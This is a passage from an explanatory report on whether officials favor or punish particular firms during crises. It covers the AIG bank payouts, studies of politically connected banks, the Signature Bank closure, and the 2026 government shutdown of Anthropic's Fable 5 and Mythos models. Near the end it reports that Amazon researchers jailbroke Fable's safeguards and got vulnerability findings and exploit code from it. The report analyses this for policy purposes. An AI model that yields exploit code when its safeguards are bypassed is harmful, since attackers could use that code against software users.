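| Merrill Lynch | 3.1 | 3.1 | 6.2 |
| Calyon | 1.2 | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| UBS | 2.5 | 1.3 | 3.8 |
| Barclays | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Bank of America | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Eight others | 4.0 | 2.6 | 6.6 |
| All 16 | 27.2 | 35.0 | 62.2 |

AIG had borrowed from the Fed to post much of the collateral. GAO estimated that New York Fed loans supplied $47.3 billion, or about 76 percent, of the total the counterparties received.

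### Two days of talks

The Fed's Board approved Maiden Lane III expecting the New York Fed to negotiate haircuts, meaning that the banks would accept less than par. An adviser had worked out three possible sets of haircuts, with totals ranging from $1.1 billion to $6.4 billion, but the New York Fed did not obtain any.

Neil Barofsky, the special inspector general for the government's $700 billion rescue fund, investigated why the counterparties were paid in full. His office, SIGTARP, published its audit in November 2009 as *Factors Affecting Efforts to Limit Payments to AIG Counterparties*. Central Banking's *Fed counters criticisms of AIG rescue* reports that the New York Fed had telephoned eight banks, the same eight named in the table. UBS said it would accept a 2 percent reduction if the others did, but the other seven refused. O'Hara reports that a French banking regulator also argued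 "forcibly" that Société Générale and Calyon could not legally accept less than par unless AIG went bankrupt.

*Public Disclosure As A Last Resort* (2010), a highly critical report by the House Oversight Committee's Republican minority, dates the calls to 6 and 7 November. GAO dates the first ones to 5 November. On the evening of Friday 7 November, Geithner accepted his staff's advice to stop asking for haircuts and to pay par.

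The New York Fed doesn't seem to have tried very hard to win concessions. Its talking points stressed that any concession was voluntary, and Baxter later told the committee's staff, "I don't know why we even bothered to ask".

The banks described an even weaker effort. GAO interviewed 14 of the 16, and only five recalled being asked for a discount. One said it had told the New York Fed it would accept 2 percent, but then heard that officials had decided to pay par. Another was still considering its offer when the New York Fed dropped the request. Two others recalled officials implying that they might not get emergency help later if they refused. The New York Fed disputes this, and says it gave every bank it called the same message. Both sides have reasons to remember the calls in their own favor, so it is hard to say how many banks refused.

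French law may also have been less of an obstacle than officials thought. A French banking official told GAO that a bank could face legal liability for accepting a discount, depending on the circumstances, especially whether all creditors took part. One French bank said its own research suggested the law would not have mattered. The New York Fed did no legal analysis because it reasoned that the French banks would not agree without their regulator's support. Geithner later told Congress that the French legal problem had not been the deciding factor.

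### How equal treatment gave each bank a veto

The New York Fed had decided to offer every bank the same terms. *Sigtarp report criticises New York Fed* (2009) points out that this effectively gave each bank a veto, because if one insisted on par, all of them would get par. A bank therefore had little to lose by refusing if it believed the government would not let AIG fail. UBS's offer had the same weakness because it depended on every other bank agreeing. The two French banks received $20.8 billion, about a third of the total, but their regulator's objection also protected the banks that received the other two-thirds.

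Barofsky thought the New York Fed should have been ready to offer American banks different terms, especially since many had just received billions in government aid. Goldman, Merrill Lynch and Bank of America together received $21.0 billion, so a 2 percent haircut on those three alone would have saved $420 million. The New York Fed replied that it would have been wrong to treat foreign banks more generously than American ones. That worry is fair, but a real legal barrier in France would have been a relevant difference between the banks.

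The Congressional Oversight Panel also thought separate deals were possible. Some banks told the Panel's staff that they neither knew nor cared what the others were getting. The Panel suggested that if several banks had accepted less than full payment, the government could have publicly shamed the holdouts.

Officials treated AIG's bank counterparties equally, which is normally evidence against favoritism. But as a group, those banks did much better than many creditors of other failing firms. Washington Mutual's unsecured bondholders had received no protection in September 2008, and Lehman's creditors had to make their claims in bankruptcy. To tell whether officials favored AIG's banks as a group, we have to compare them with creditors of other failing firms rather than with one another.

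The equal terms also had unequal effects. Suppose two banks each own CDOs with a face value of $1 billion that are now worth $600 million. One has collected $400 million in collateral from AIG and the other $200 million. If AIG fails, the first bank has $1 billion in CDOs and cash, and the second has $800 million. Paying both banks par therefore gives the first nothing extra and the second $200 million, leaving aside the risk of further price falls.

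The banks' situations differed widely. In late October 2008, according to GAO, the collateral covered about 44 percent of the loss at one bank and 197 percent at another. A New York Fed adviser estimated that under extreme economic stress one bank's CDOs would lose 75 percent of their face value and another's only 1 percent. New York Fed officials agreed that the situations differed but said that tailored deals would have taken too long. They may be right, but offering every bank par was worth most to those with the least collateral and the worst assets.

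### The New York Fed's defense

The New York Fed says it had little bargaining power. A company in trouble can usually persuade creditors to take less by pointing out that they would get even less in bankruptcy. But the government had already rescued AIG, and the banks expected it to protect that investment. Threatening bankruptcy might also have revived the panic that the rescue was supposed to stop.

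The Congressional Oversight Panel partly agreed. It found that the government had seriously undermined its own leverage but might have had more than it realized. On 7 November the cost of insuring against an AIG default was close to its level on 16 September, just before the rescue, so investors evidently still thought AIG might default. Also that month, a division of BlackRock reported that AIG could probably reach settlements saving billions of dollars, according to Time's *Quotes of the Day* (2010). The New York Fed, however, expected small discounts at best.

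The government probably had its best chance to win haircuts in September, when it could have made them a condition of the original loan. The Panel criticized it for not doing so. The threat of bankruptcy was credible then, but officials had only hours to act, and Geithner believed AIG had to pay everyone in full to stop the panic.

Officials also cited the banks' contract rights. AIG could not impose a haircut, because paying less than it owed would have been a default. Clauses in its other contracts could then have allowed more creditors to demand their money, forcing AIG into the bankruptcy that the Fed was trying to prevent. This is a strong argument against imposing haircuts, but a weaker one against pressing the banks to accept them voluntarily. The contracts also did not entitle the banks to full payment in November 2008. GAO explains that even if a CDO defaulted, AIG would not have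 had to cover the lost principal until the CDO matured, possibly years later. The banks were getting their money early and would no longer depend on AIG, so they might have accepted a discount in return.

The argument from credit ratings is stronger. Officials feared that the rating agencies would react badly to an attempt to pay less than in full, and that long talks would run past 10 November. The September downgrade had led to demands for tens of billions of dollars in cash. The New York Fed's adviser put the possible haircuts at $6.4 billion at most, so even a modest risk of another downgrade could have outweighed the savings.

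The New York Fed supervised some of the banks and thought it improper to use that power to win concessions. Barofsky criticized it for not using this "considerable leverage", according to ABC News' *Watchdog*. The New York Fed has the stronger argument, because a supervisor that threatens banks to save money for a company it has rescued could also threaten them for worse reasons, and outsiders would find it hard to tell the difference.

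The audit's main answer to the argument about contracts was that the government had sought concessions from the creditors of General Motors and Chrysler, so it evidently didn't regard every creditor's contract as untouchable. But the comparison with AIG is imperfect, because both carmakers went through bankruptcy in 2009 and their creditors faced a threat that AIG's banks did not. The government had removed that threat for AIG during a panic, when losses at one bank could spread quickly to others. Either a preference for banks or a fear of contagion would explain the different treatment.

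According to Insurance Journal (2009), Barofsky acknowledged in his audit that officials had good reasons to save AIG and were right to be reluctant to break its contracts. In their joint response, the Fed and the New York Fed said they had acted to protect AIG's insurance customers as well as the banks. This helps justify keeping AIG alive, but it doesn't explain why the banks had to be paid in full.

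### The Oversight Panel and the charge about Goldman

In June 2010, the Congressional Oversight Panel voted 4-0 to adopt a report that rejected officials' claim that they faced a "binary choice" between letting AIG fail and rescuing it with full payment for everyone. The Panel said officials had given "wholly inadequate" attention to taking over AIG's swaps, although it admitted that this plan faced legal and financial obstacles. It also noted that the New York Fed had sent relatively junior people to negotiate while its leaders expected them to fail, and concluded that the New York Fed was just "going through the motions".

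Conflicts of interest also troubled the Panel. In September the government had left the search for a private rescue of AIG to JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs, both of which stood to gain from a public rescue. Lawyers who had represented the banks in that search began working for the Fed within minutes of its failure. The Panel said that such ties created a perception that the government was quietly helping banking insiders. This finding concerns appearances and does not explain why officials decided to pay par.

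The case that officials were helping Goldman in particular is weak. Goldman got the same terms as the other banks and less money than Société Générale. Banks based outside the United States received about $40 billion, nearly two-thirds of the total, according to the Panel's figures.

Goldman also says that an AIG default would have done it no material direct harm. It held billions of dollars in collateral from AIG and had bought protection against an AIG failure from other large financial institutions. The Panel could not fully check this, because Goldman declined to say who had sold it the protection. Those sellers might have struggled to pay in the chaos after an AIG bankruptcy. If Goldman was right, it gained little from full payment compared with a default. It still had good reason to resist a haircut, because its protection would not have covered a voluntary concession and a 2 percent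 haircut would have cost it $280 million.

There is better evidence that officials wanted to help the banks generally. Geithner and Baxter told Barofsky that the banks' financial condition had not been a relevant factor in the decision to pay par. But the House Oversight Committee's Republican report shows that on 22 October a New York Fed official had emailed Geithner about a call with the Board's staff. She wrote that buying the CDOs seemed to "remove considerably more uncertainty for the firms and arguably for the system". The email makes it harder to believe that the banks' condition was irrelevant, but it is weak evidence of favoritism, because a central bank has legitimate reasons to want to reduce uncertainty during a panic.

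### The dispute over the banks' names

For four months after the announcement of Maiden Lane III, the authorities did not publish the names of the banks it had paid. AIG had to report the transactions to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and the New York Fed's lawyers edited its drafts. They crossed out a sentence saying that the banks had received 100 percent of par. A New York Fed official had told colleagues in November that they did not want to disclose the par price "unless absolutely necessary".

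AIG's filings in December 2008 also left out a schedule that listed the banks, the securities and the prices. When the SEC objected, AIG asked to keep the schedule confidential, with arguments the New York Fed had helped shape. Senators criticized the secrecy when the Fed's vice chairman, Donald Kohn, testified on 5 March 2009. AIG then considered publishing everything, but the New York Fed persuaded it not to. On 16 March the company released the banks' names and the total for each.

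The New York Fed argued that the schedule was commercially sensitive and that publishing it could reduce the prices Maiden Lane III got for the CDOs. This is a reasonable argument for hiding the details of individual securities, which the SEC agreed to keep secret until November 2018, but a poor one for hiding the banks' names. Barofsky found no sign that publishing the names had harmed AIG, the market or the banks' legitimate interests, and Baxter admitted that the warnings against this had proved unfounded.

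The Republican staff called the episode a cover-up, but GAO concluded that the New York Fed influenced AIG's filings without directing what the company disclosed. GAO also found internal messages expressing concern that disclosure could attract lawsuits and requests for documents. Officials may hide an honest decision because it is embarrassing, so the secrecy does not prove favoritism. But until March 2009 it kept the public from checking which banks had benefited.

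### Maiden Lane III's profit

The New York Fed sold the last of Maiden Lane III's securities in August 2012 and reported a net gain to the public of about $6.6 billion. Defenders of the payments had predicted a profit, and a Treasury spokesman had called the investments "very sensible".

The gain looks larger than it was because Maiden Lane III's accounts include the $27.1 billion it paid for the CDOs but leave out the $35.0 billion in collateral that the banks kept. If the CDOs had eventually brought in $40 billion, Maiden Lane III would have shown a gain of $12.9 billion before expenses. But AIG and the New York Fed together would have paid $62.1 billion for them, a loss of $22.1 billion. Much of that loss came from AIG's earlier decision to insure bad securities, not from Maiden Lane III. Still, the government owned nearly 80 percent of AIG, so the Republican staff reasonably objected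 to counting only the part of the deal that made money.

The public's profit did not come at the banks' expense. A bank with both a CDO and a swap from AIG could expect par at most, so it gave up nothing by selling at par before CDO prices recovered. If every bank had accepted a 2 percent haircut, the public would have gained about $1.2 billion more.

The profit and the New York Fed's stress tests are better evidence that the loan was prudent than that officials showed no favoritism. In the most extreme test, the CDOs lost 57 percent of their face value and were still worth about $26.7 billion, more than the $24.3 billion loan. But a safe loan can still favor the people who receive the money. The charge of favoritism is about why these banks were paid in full when other firms' creditors took losses. Maiden Lane III would have made the same profit whether officials feared another Lehman or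 wanted to protect the banks.

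## Do political connections affect which firms are helped or punished?

Lehman and AIG are hard to judge partly because so few firms were comparable to either. The government's aid to ordinary banks allows many more comparisons. In October 2008 the Treasury began using the $700 billion rescue fund, the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), to buy preferred stock in banks. It invested $204.9 billion in 707 institutions. Apart from a few of the largest, banks applied on the same two-page form, and officials were supposed to use the same criteria for all of them. Researchers could therefore check whether banks with political connections did better than similar banks without them.

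### Connected banks and bailout money

In *The Politics of Government Investment*, Duchin and Sosyura (2011) used company filings to work out which listed banks had applied for government money. Their sample of 529 banks leaves out the eight largest early recipients, which would probably have received money whatever their connections. In the sample, 424 banks applied and officials approved 337 of them.

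Officials approved 86.0 percent of applicants with a director who worked or had worked in government, mainly at the Treasury or a banking regulator, and 76.6 percent of the others. After the researchers controlled for size, age and financial condition, the gap was 9.1 percentage points. Banks with headquarters in the district of a member of two key House subcommittees were 6.3 points more likely to be approved. Lobbying and campaign contributions were also associated with more approvals, but fewer than 40 banks in the sample did either, so those results are less certain. For comparison, a one-standard-deviation increase in a bank's earnings raised its chance of approval by 9.0 points, and the same increase in size raised it by 16.9 points.

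The best alternative explanation is that officials knew things about the banks that the researchers did not. Regulators score each bank's health after inspecting it, but the scores are confidential, so Duchin and Sosyura had to estimate them from public accounts. A bank that recruits a former regulator might also be better run in ways an examiner would notice.

If connected directors were merely a sign of a good bank, banks that had one in 2006–2007 but not in 2008–2009 should also have done well, but they had no significant advantage. Neither did banks that gave money to congressional challengers who lost in 2008. The effect remained after matching each connected bank with an unconnected one of similar size in the same state. These checks make the rival explanation less likely, though a bank that has just lost a well-connected director may have changed in other ways.

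After the program, quarterly stock returns for the most connected quarter of recipient banks fell by 1.4 percentage points relative to the least connected quarter, although the two groups had performed about equally well before it. This suggests that officials accepted some weaker banks because of their connections. If connections had instead helped honest officials learn which banks were sound, the connected banks they chose should have performed better.

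*Corporate Lobbying, Political Connections, and the Bailout of Banks* also found that politically engaged banks were more likely to receive money from the same program, and that they received it earlier. Akin and colleagues studied bank insiders who traded their own bank's shares. Insider buying was associated with higher returns when the bank's bailout was announced at connected banks, but not at unconnected ones. Insiders at connected banks may have learned early what the government would do, which would be an unfair advantage, but a different one from receiving a more lenient decision.

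### Bailouts in 35 countries

Faccio, Masulis and McConnell (2006), in *Political Connections and Corporate Bailouts*, identified 450 listed companies in 35 countries that had a political connection at the start of 1997. In most cases, a top officer or large shareholder was a member of parliament, a minister or a head of state. In others, the connection was through a relative or friend. They paired each company with an unconnected one of similar size in the same industry, from the same country where possible, and searched news reports for bailouts through 2002.

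Governments bailed out 51 of the connected companies (11.3 percent) and 20 of the others (4.4 percent). The connected companies did not seem to get into trouble more often, since their average profitability was similar to that of the others in four of the six years. With controls for size, debt, profitability and other factors, the estimated chance of a bailout was 4.9 percent for a connected company and 2.2 percent for an unconnected one. In countries that received loans from the International Monetary Fund or the World Bank, the chances were 18.8 percent for a connected company and 9.2 percent for an unconnected one.

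One weakness is that the researchers took 96 of the connected companies from earlier studies, several of which concerned Malaysia and Indonesia. Governments bailed out 26 percent of these companies, which may have been included in those studies because they were the most notorious cases. But among the 306 companies with a politician as a top officer or large shareholder, governments still bailed out 7.5 percent, compared with 3.6 percent of the companies they were paired with.

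The results are also weak evidence about the United States, which had only ten connected companies in the sample, one of which was bailed out. A third of all the bailouts of connected companies were in Malaysia. In Britain, which had the most connected companies, the government bailed out five of them and three of the companies they were paired with, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

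### What investors expected from Geithner

On 21 November 2008, news leaked that President-elect Obama would nominate Geithner as Treasury secretary. In *The value of connections in turbulent times*, Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2016) examined how the shares of 603 financial firms responded. They used Geithner's published calendar to find firms whose executives had met him, and records of nonprofit boards and business groups to find executives who knew him personally. They also used a cruder measure of connection, whether a firm had its headquarters in New York.

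Share prices were moving sharply that month, so the researchers calculated abnormal returns. They used how each firm's shares usually moved with the market to predict its return, then subtracted that prediction from the actual return. For example, if a bank's shares usually rise 1.5 percent when the market rises 1 percent, they would be expected to rise about 6 percent on a day when the market gains 4 percent. If they rise 10 percent instead, the abnormal return is about 4 percent.

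Shares of connected firms gained about 6 percent more than those of comparable unconnected firms by the end of the first full trading day, and about 12 percent more after ten days. When Geithner's unpaid taxes put his confirmation in doubt in January 2009, connected firms' shares seem to have fallen, but that estimate is imprecise.

The most serious alternative explanation is that connected firms gained because of the government's second rescue of Citigroup, announced on the weekend between the leak and the official nomination. Citigroup had more connections to Geithner than any other firm. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore dropped Citigroup and the 10% of firms whose shares moved most closely with it. The effect remained, but only 15 firms with meetings and nine with personal ties were left, so a few unusual firms could have affected the result. Firms with ties to the other candidates for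 the job did not show the same gains.

Even if the estimate is right, it measures what investors expected, not what Geithner did. In 2009 and 2010, connected firms were no more profitable than others, and their market value relative to their assets was no higher. Acemoglu and colleagues found no sign of impropriety. They think investors expected an official in a crisis to take advice from people he already knew and to hire some of them. Geithner did fill most senior posts with people he knew, many of them from Wall Street. An official can favor familiar firms without intending to, because he hears their views first.

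The value of connections probably depends on how much discretion officials have. Investors did not bid up connected firms when presidents nominated other recent Treasury secretaries in calmer times. For example, Goldman Sachs's shares fell when President Bush nominated Paulson, its chief executive, in 2006.

### Bailed-out banks and their competitors

A bailout can also help a bank take business from its rivals. Berger and Roman (2013), in *Did TARP banks get competitive advantages?*, compared bailout recipients with other banks, using data on 7,323 US banks from 2005 to 2012. They used difference-in-differences, which takes the change in the recipients' market share after the program began and subtracts the change at other banks. This removes fixed differences between the two groups and any trend that affected both.

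They found that TARP raised a recipient's share of its local market by 0.45 percentage points. The average share was 4.92 percent, so this was a relative increase of about 9 percent:

0.45 ÷ 4.92 = 0.091.

Recipients also gained market power, measured as the gap between a bank's prices and costs, divided by its prices. This measure rose by about 75 percent of its average level, and the figure was nearly the same in the published version (summarized in CFA Institute, 2016). Most of the gain came from lower costs, probably because depositors and lenders thought recipients were safer and accepted lower interest.

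But the Treasury preferred healthier banks, which might have grown faster anyway. The gains were also largest at the roughly one-fifth of recipients that repaid the government early, which were probably among the strongest banks. Berger and Roman tried to correct for this by matching recipients to banks of similar size, capital and profitability, and the main results held. They also used banks' political connections to predict which would receive money, assuming that connections affect market share only through the bailout. That assumption is doubtful, since a well-connected bank may have other advantages over its competitors.

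*Did TARP Distort Competition Among Sound Banks?* studied banks that received no TARP money. Those with a higher predicted chance of a bailout charged more for loans and paid depositors a smaller premium for risk, but their loans and deposits did not grow faster. This suggests that an expectation of government protection may raise a bank's profit margins without helping it take customers from others. The finding doesn't refute Berger and Roman, who studied banks that did receive money.

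The clearest example of a bank losing out was National City, a large Ohio bank with heavy mortgage losses. In late October 2008 it learned that the Treasury might not approve its application and agreed to sell itself to PNC, according to Acemoglu and colleagues. PNC received about $7.6 billion from the same program. Critics complained that the government had paid one bank to take over another. Officials could answer that the program was for viable banks and that PNC was in better condition, a relevant difference if true. But few people outside the Treasury understood the criteria, so National City's shareholders could hardly check whether officials had applied them fairly.

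### Lobbying and enforcement

Enforcement actions resemble an emergency halt more closely than bailouts do. In *Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions*, Lambert (2019) used data on all US commercial and savings banks from around the financial crisis. He estimated that regulators were 44.7 percent less likely to take severe formal action against a bank that lobbied than against a similar one that did not. If a bank would otherwise have had a 10 percent chance of such an action, lobbying would reduce it to about 5.5 percent.

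Better behavior is unlikely to explain why lobbying banks get fewer penalties. In a summary for the Cato Institute, Lambert reports that these banks also had a 12 percent higher risk of default and a return on assets almost 50 percent lower. He thinks this fits regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees, but he concedes that it is hard to rule out that lobbying works partly by giving regulators honest information.

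Papadimitri and Wohlschlegel (2023) develop that alternative in *Informational Lobbying and Regulatory Enforcement*, using a model that shows why an honest regulator might go easier on some firms that lobby. The model addresses the objection that if lobbying made a bank less likely to get caught, guilty banks would lobby most, and a sensible regulator would investigate the lobbyists first.

In the model, a firm gains *g* by breaking a rule. The regulator's investigation would find evidence against a guilty firm with probability *p*, and the punishment would cost the firm *T*. The investigation might also wrongly find evidence against an innocent firm, with the smaller probability λ*p*. A firm that breaks the rule expects *g* − *pT*, and a firm that complies expects −λ*pT*. Breaking the rule therefore pays when

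*g* > (1 − λ)*pT*.

Suppose the punishment costs $100 million, λ is 0.1 and the regulator investigates every bank hard enough to make *p* 20 percent. Banks that would gain less than $18 million from breaking the rule will comply. If one bank can prove that it would gain only $2 million, the regulator can cut *p* to 3 percent for that bank and still deter it. A bank that would gain $120 million will break the rule even if *p* is 100 percent, so investigating it deters nothing. In both cases, the regulator can shift effort to banks where investigating makes more difference. In this model, lobbying is a costly way for a bank to show the regulator how much it would gain.

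Papadimitri and Wohlschlegel examined 173 large US bank holding companies and their subsidiaries. They used the quality of a company's governance as a rough measure of how well it could manage risk. Lobbying was associated with fewer enforcement actions against the subsidiaries of well-governed companies, but more against those of badly governed ones. This fits a regulator who learns something from lobbying and acts on it, but is hard to explain if any bank can buy leniency.

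The two studies cover different groups of banks, so both could be right. Banks that lobby seem to face lighter enforcement on average, but it is unclear how much of that is favoritism. Even without favoritism, the result can be unfair, because an equally safe small bank may not be able to afford to lobby. Few people would call it fair, either, when a regulator saves money by giving up on firms that no penalty would deter.

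Igan, Lambert and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Winning Connections?*, a study of the FDIC's auctions of failed banks between 2007 and 2014. Bidders that lobbied were more likely to win, and the extra cost to the FDIC from their wins equaled about 16 percent of its total losses on failed banks. Winners that lobbied also performed worse afterward, which is evidence against the idea that the FDIC had simply picked the most capable buyers. But banks that lobby may also bid for failed banks that are harder to value, which could explain some of the extra cost.

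These studies mostly measure whether connected firms escape a penalty, and provide much less evidence about whether officials single out opponents for punishment, which is the other danger of a selective halt. In *Politics and Finance*, a review of the research, Akey, Gupta and Lewellen (2025) conclude that political ties usually benefit shareholders and bring bailouts and lighter enforcement, but can be costly during political disruption. Ties to one set of politicians may hurt a firm when another takes power.

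### The closure of Signature Bank

Signature Bank is a disputed case of possible punishment. New York's Department of Financial Services closed it on 12 March 2023, two days after Silicon Valley Bank failed, and handed it to the FDIC. About a fifth of Signature's deposits came from cryptocurrency businesses. One of its directors was Barney Frank, a former congressman who had helped write the 2010 law that tightened bank regulation after the financial crisis. He told CNBC that the bank was solvent and that regulators had wanted to send "a very strong anti-crypto message".

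The New York regulator replied that the decision had "nothing to do with crypto". It said the bank had failed to provide reliable and consistent data over the weekend, and that officials had therefore lost confidence in its leaders. Customers had withdrawn about a fifth of the bank's deposits in a few hours on the Friday.

In its review that April, the FDIC blamed poor management, saying Signature had grown too fast, relied heavily on uninsured deposits and failed to understand the risks of depending on crypto customers. The FDIC also criticized its own supervision as too slow. GAO, which had no part in the closure, also cited risky growth and weak management of cash in its preliminary review. These findings support the regulators' account. But the reviews mainly covered why the bank failed and how well examiners had supervised it, and did not settle whether officials would have given a similar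 bank without crypto customers more time.

First Republic Bank is a possible comparison. It also suffered a severe run that March, had no comparable crypto business, and stayed open until 1 May. But eleven large banks had deposited $30 billion to support it, and its state regulator was California's rather than New York's. Frank's supporters could also point out that the bank that took over most of Signature's deposits left out about $4 billion from its crypto business. A hostile regulator could explain that, but so could a buyer who did not want the risk. The available evidence favors the official explanation, but it does not rule out that dislike of crypto made officials less patient.

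### From averages to a single decision

A statistical study can show that connected firms did better as a group, but it can't identify which of them benefited because of a connection. In Duchin and Sosyura's study, officials approved about 86 of every 100 applicants with a connected director. If connections caused the whole 9.1-point gap, about 77 of those 100 would have been approved anyway, and about 9 of the 86 approvals depended on connections. Anyone who attributed an approval to favoritism, knowing only that the bank had a connected director, would be wrong about nine times in ten.

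In Faccio and colleagues' study, the estimated bailout rates without international loans were 4.9 percent for connected companies and 2.2 percent for the rest, so connections would account for slightly more than half of the connected companies' bailouts. That still wouldn't prove favoritism in a particular case, because the figure is an average over countries with very different governments and depends on the study having controlled for every important difference between the companies.

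The averages also don't show who was responsible. Duchin and Sosyura could not tell whether connected banks got more help with their applications, an easier review by their regulator or a more favorable decision at the Treasury. A regulator might have removed some unconnected banks before a Treasury official treated every application he received fairly.

Proving favoritism in a single case requires records and testimony. OneUnited, a Boston bank, received $12 million from TARP in December 2008, although it had little capital left and was under an FDIC order over its lending practices and executive pay. Duchin and Sosyura report that Frank, who then chaired the House Financial Services Committee, acknowledged that he had put a provision into the law to help the bank and had recommended the bank to regulators. Representative Maxine Waters, whose husband owned shares in OneUnited, had helped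 arrange meetings between the bank and the Treasury. The House Ethics Committee investigated her and cleared her in 2012. The record shows that politicians intervened, but not whether the Treasury would have refused the money otherwise.

There are too few frontier AI developers, and there have been too few emergency halts, to estimate averages like these. A developer that suspected favoritism would need to know who had contacted the officials, what evidence the officials had about its model and its competitors' models, and when they decided.

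## What happened when the US government stopped one company's AI models in June 2026?

Reporters found out within a week who had contacted officials about Anthropic's models and roughly when the officials decided to act. The government's evidence about those models and competitors' models is still mostly secret, so the reasons for the decision are harder to establish than the sequence of events.

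### From release to shutdown

In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks. Through a program called Project Glasswing, the company gave it only to selected organizations so that they could repair their own systems. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release. The order ruled out mandatory licensing.

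On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released a newer model in two versions, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Claude Fable 5, which used the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, went on general release. The safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the release several times and officials had not objected, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

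Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of getting an AI model to give outputs that its safeguards should block. The jailbreak led Fable to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon told Anthropic, and on Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told the government.

Accounts differ on how this came about. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy mentioned the flaw on a call with the White House about something else, and that officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a person who said Amazon was responding to the administration's request for feedback. If so, officials were collecting opinions on the model before Amazon raised its concerns. Axios reports that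 at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, but does not name them.

On Friday morning senior officials met to discuss the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take Fable and Mythos down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke to about half a dozen officials in three calls and argued that the problem was minor. At 5:21 p.m. the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and by about 10 p.m. it had taken both models offline.

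The government issued its order about a day after Jassy's warning. The Fed moved even faster on Bear Stearns in March 2008, but Bear was going to file for bankruptcy the next morning, whereas officials set the June 2026 deadline themselves. Their haste makes sense if they thought attackers might find the same jailbreak at any moment, since Fable was already in public use. It is harder to see why they could not spend part of that day describing the threat in writing.

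### The "is informed" letter

Lutnick used export controls, the rules on what US companies may send abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can write such rules for a whole class of technology after asking for public comment. BIS can also skip that process by privately sending one company an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires the company to have a license for a certain export. Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, often before publishing wider restrictions, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

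The tool is selective by design. A competitor with the same product can keep selling until it gets its own letter, so it is normal that the letter bound only Anthropic. It is harder to explain why officials sent no similar letter to anyone else.

The letter required a license before Anthropic could supply either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). It also covered foreigners inside the United States. Under the deemed-export rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil counts as exporting it to that person's home country. On the government's reading, if a Canadian engineer on a temporary visa asked Fable a question from her desk at a Chicago bank, Anthropic would be exporting to Canada.

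The ban also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. It took effect immediately, and the company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it could comply only by cutting off everyone, including Americans. Officials had spent the day asking for a full withdrawal, so they probably wanted the shutdown.

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the letter. A 2018 statute lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A regulation also lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. BIS had never used that regulation to restrict all foreigners, including citizens of allied countries.

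It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. The user sends a question and gets an answer but never receives the model's weights. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS advised that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the export rules to remote access to controlled technology, which would be unnecessary if the rules already covered it. The government might reply that foreigners can copy a model by training another one on its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this reply is weak, because BIS has said that potential access to a technology does not by itself count as releasing it.

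The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein is more sympathetic in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). He finds the legal framework at least plausible, because the rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, and a model's instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. But he says a ban on all foreign access would be justified only if Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate, which is the point in dispute. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. The government withdrew the controls a week later.

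As with the Fed's rescues of Bear Stearns and AIG, a strained reading of the law is not by itself evidence of favoritism. It would be more suspicious if officials declined to stretch it as far against a similar company.

The letter also needed little agreement inside the government. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and none was necessary, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments do review ordinary license applications. Gordon and Muller's safeguard for financial rescues, which required three agencies to agree, had no counterpart here. Treasury and White House officials did take part in the calls, and Bessent was a key negotiator, according to a Bloomberg report in Insurance Journal. Like Paulson in the Lehman case, he had a large role in a decision that legally belonged to someone else.

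### The government's case

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, gave the fullest public account on 13 June, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He said that a partner both sides trusted had shown a way around Fable's safeguards. He said officials asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and "reluctantly" imposed the controls when Amodei declined.

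The warning was credible. Amazon had tested the model, and its investment of at least $13 billion in Anthropic gave it a strong reason not to invent a problem. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the National Security Agency had looked at Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof".

Anthropic's own warnings also supported the government's case. The company had said that Mythos-class models were too dangerous for the general public because of their hacking skills, and Fable was such a model with safeguards added. Officials could reasonably argue that they didn't need to wait for a jailbreak that caused damage, because any bypass was a reason to doubt the safeguards, and without them the public would have access to Mythos.

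Officials gave two reasons for acting against Anthropic alone. One official told Axios that other models did not exceed the level Mythos had set, and that any future model at that level would have to go through the administration. According to Digital Today, an official also told The Information that the controls would not extend to other companies because they were a response to Anthropic's refusal to fix its models.

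A rule based on capability would cover every developer with a Mythos-level model, even those that cooperated, while a rule based on refusal would cover any developer that refused, perhaps even over a weaker model. Officials had announced neither rule before they acted, though they may have meant to combine the two.

*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organizations to an approved list of 111, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of Chinese ties. The National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's release.
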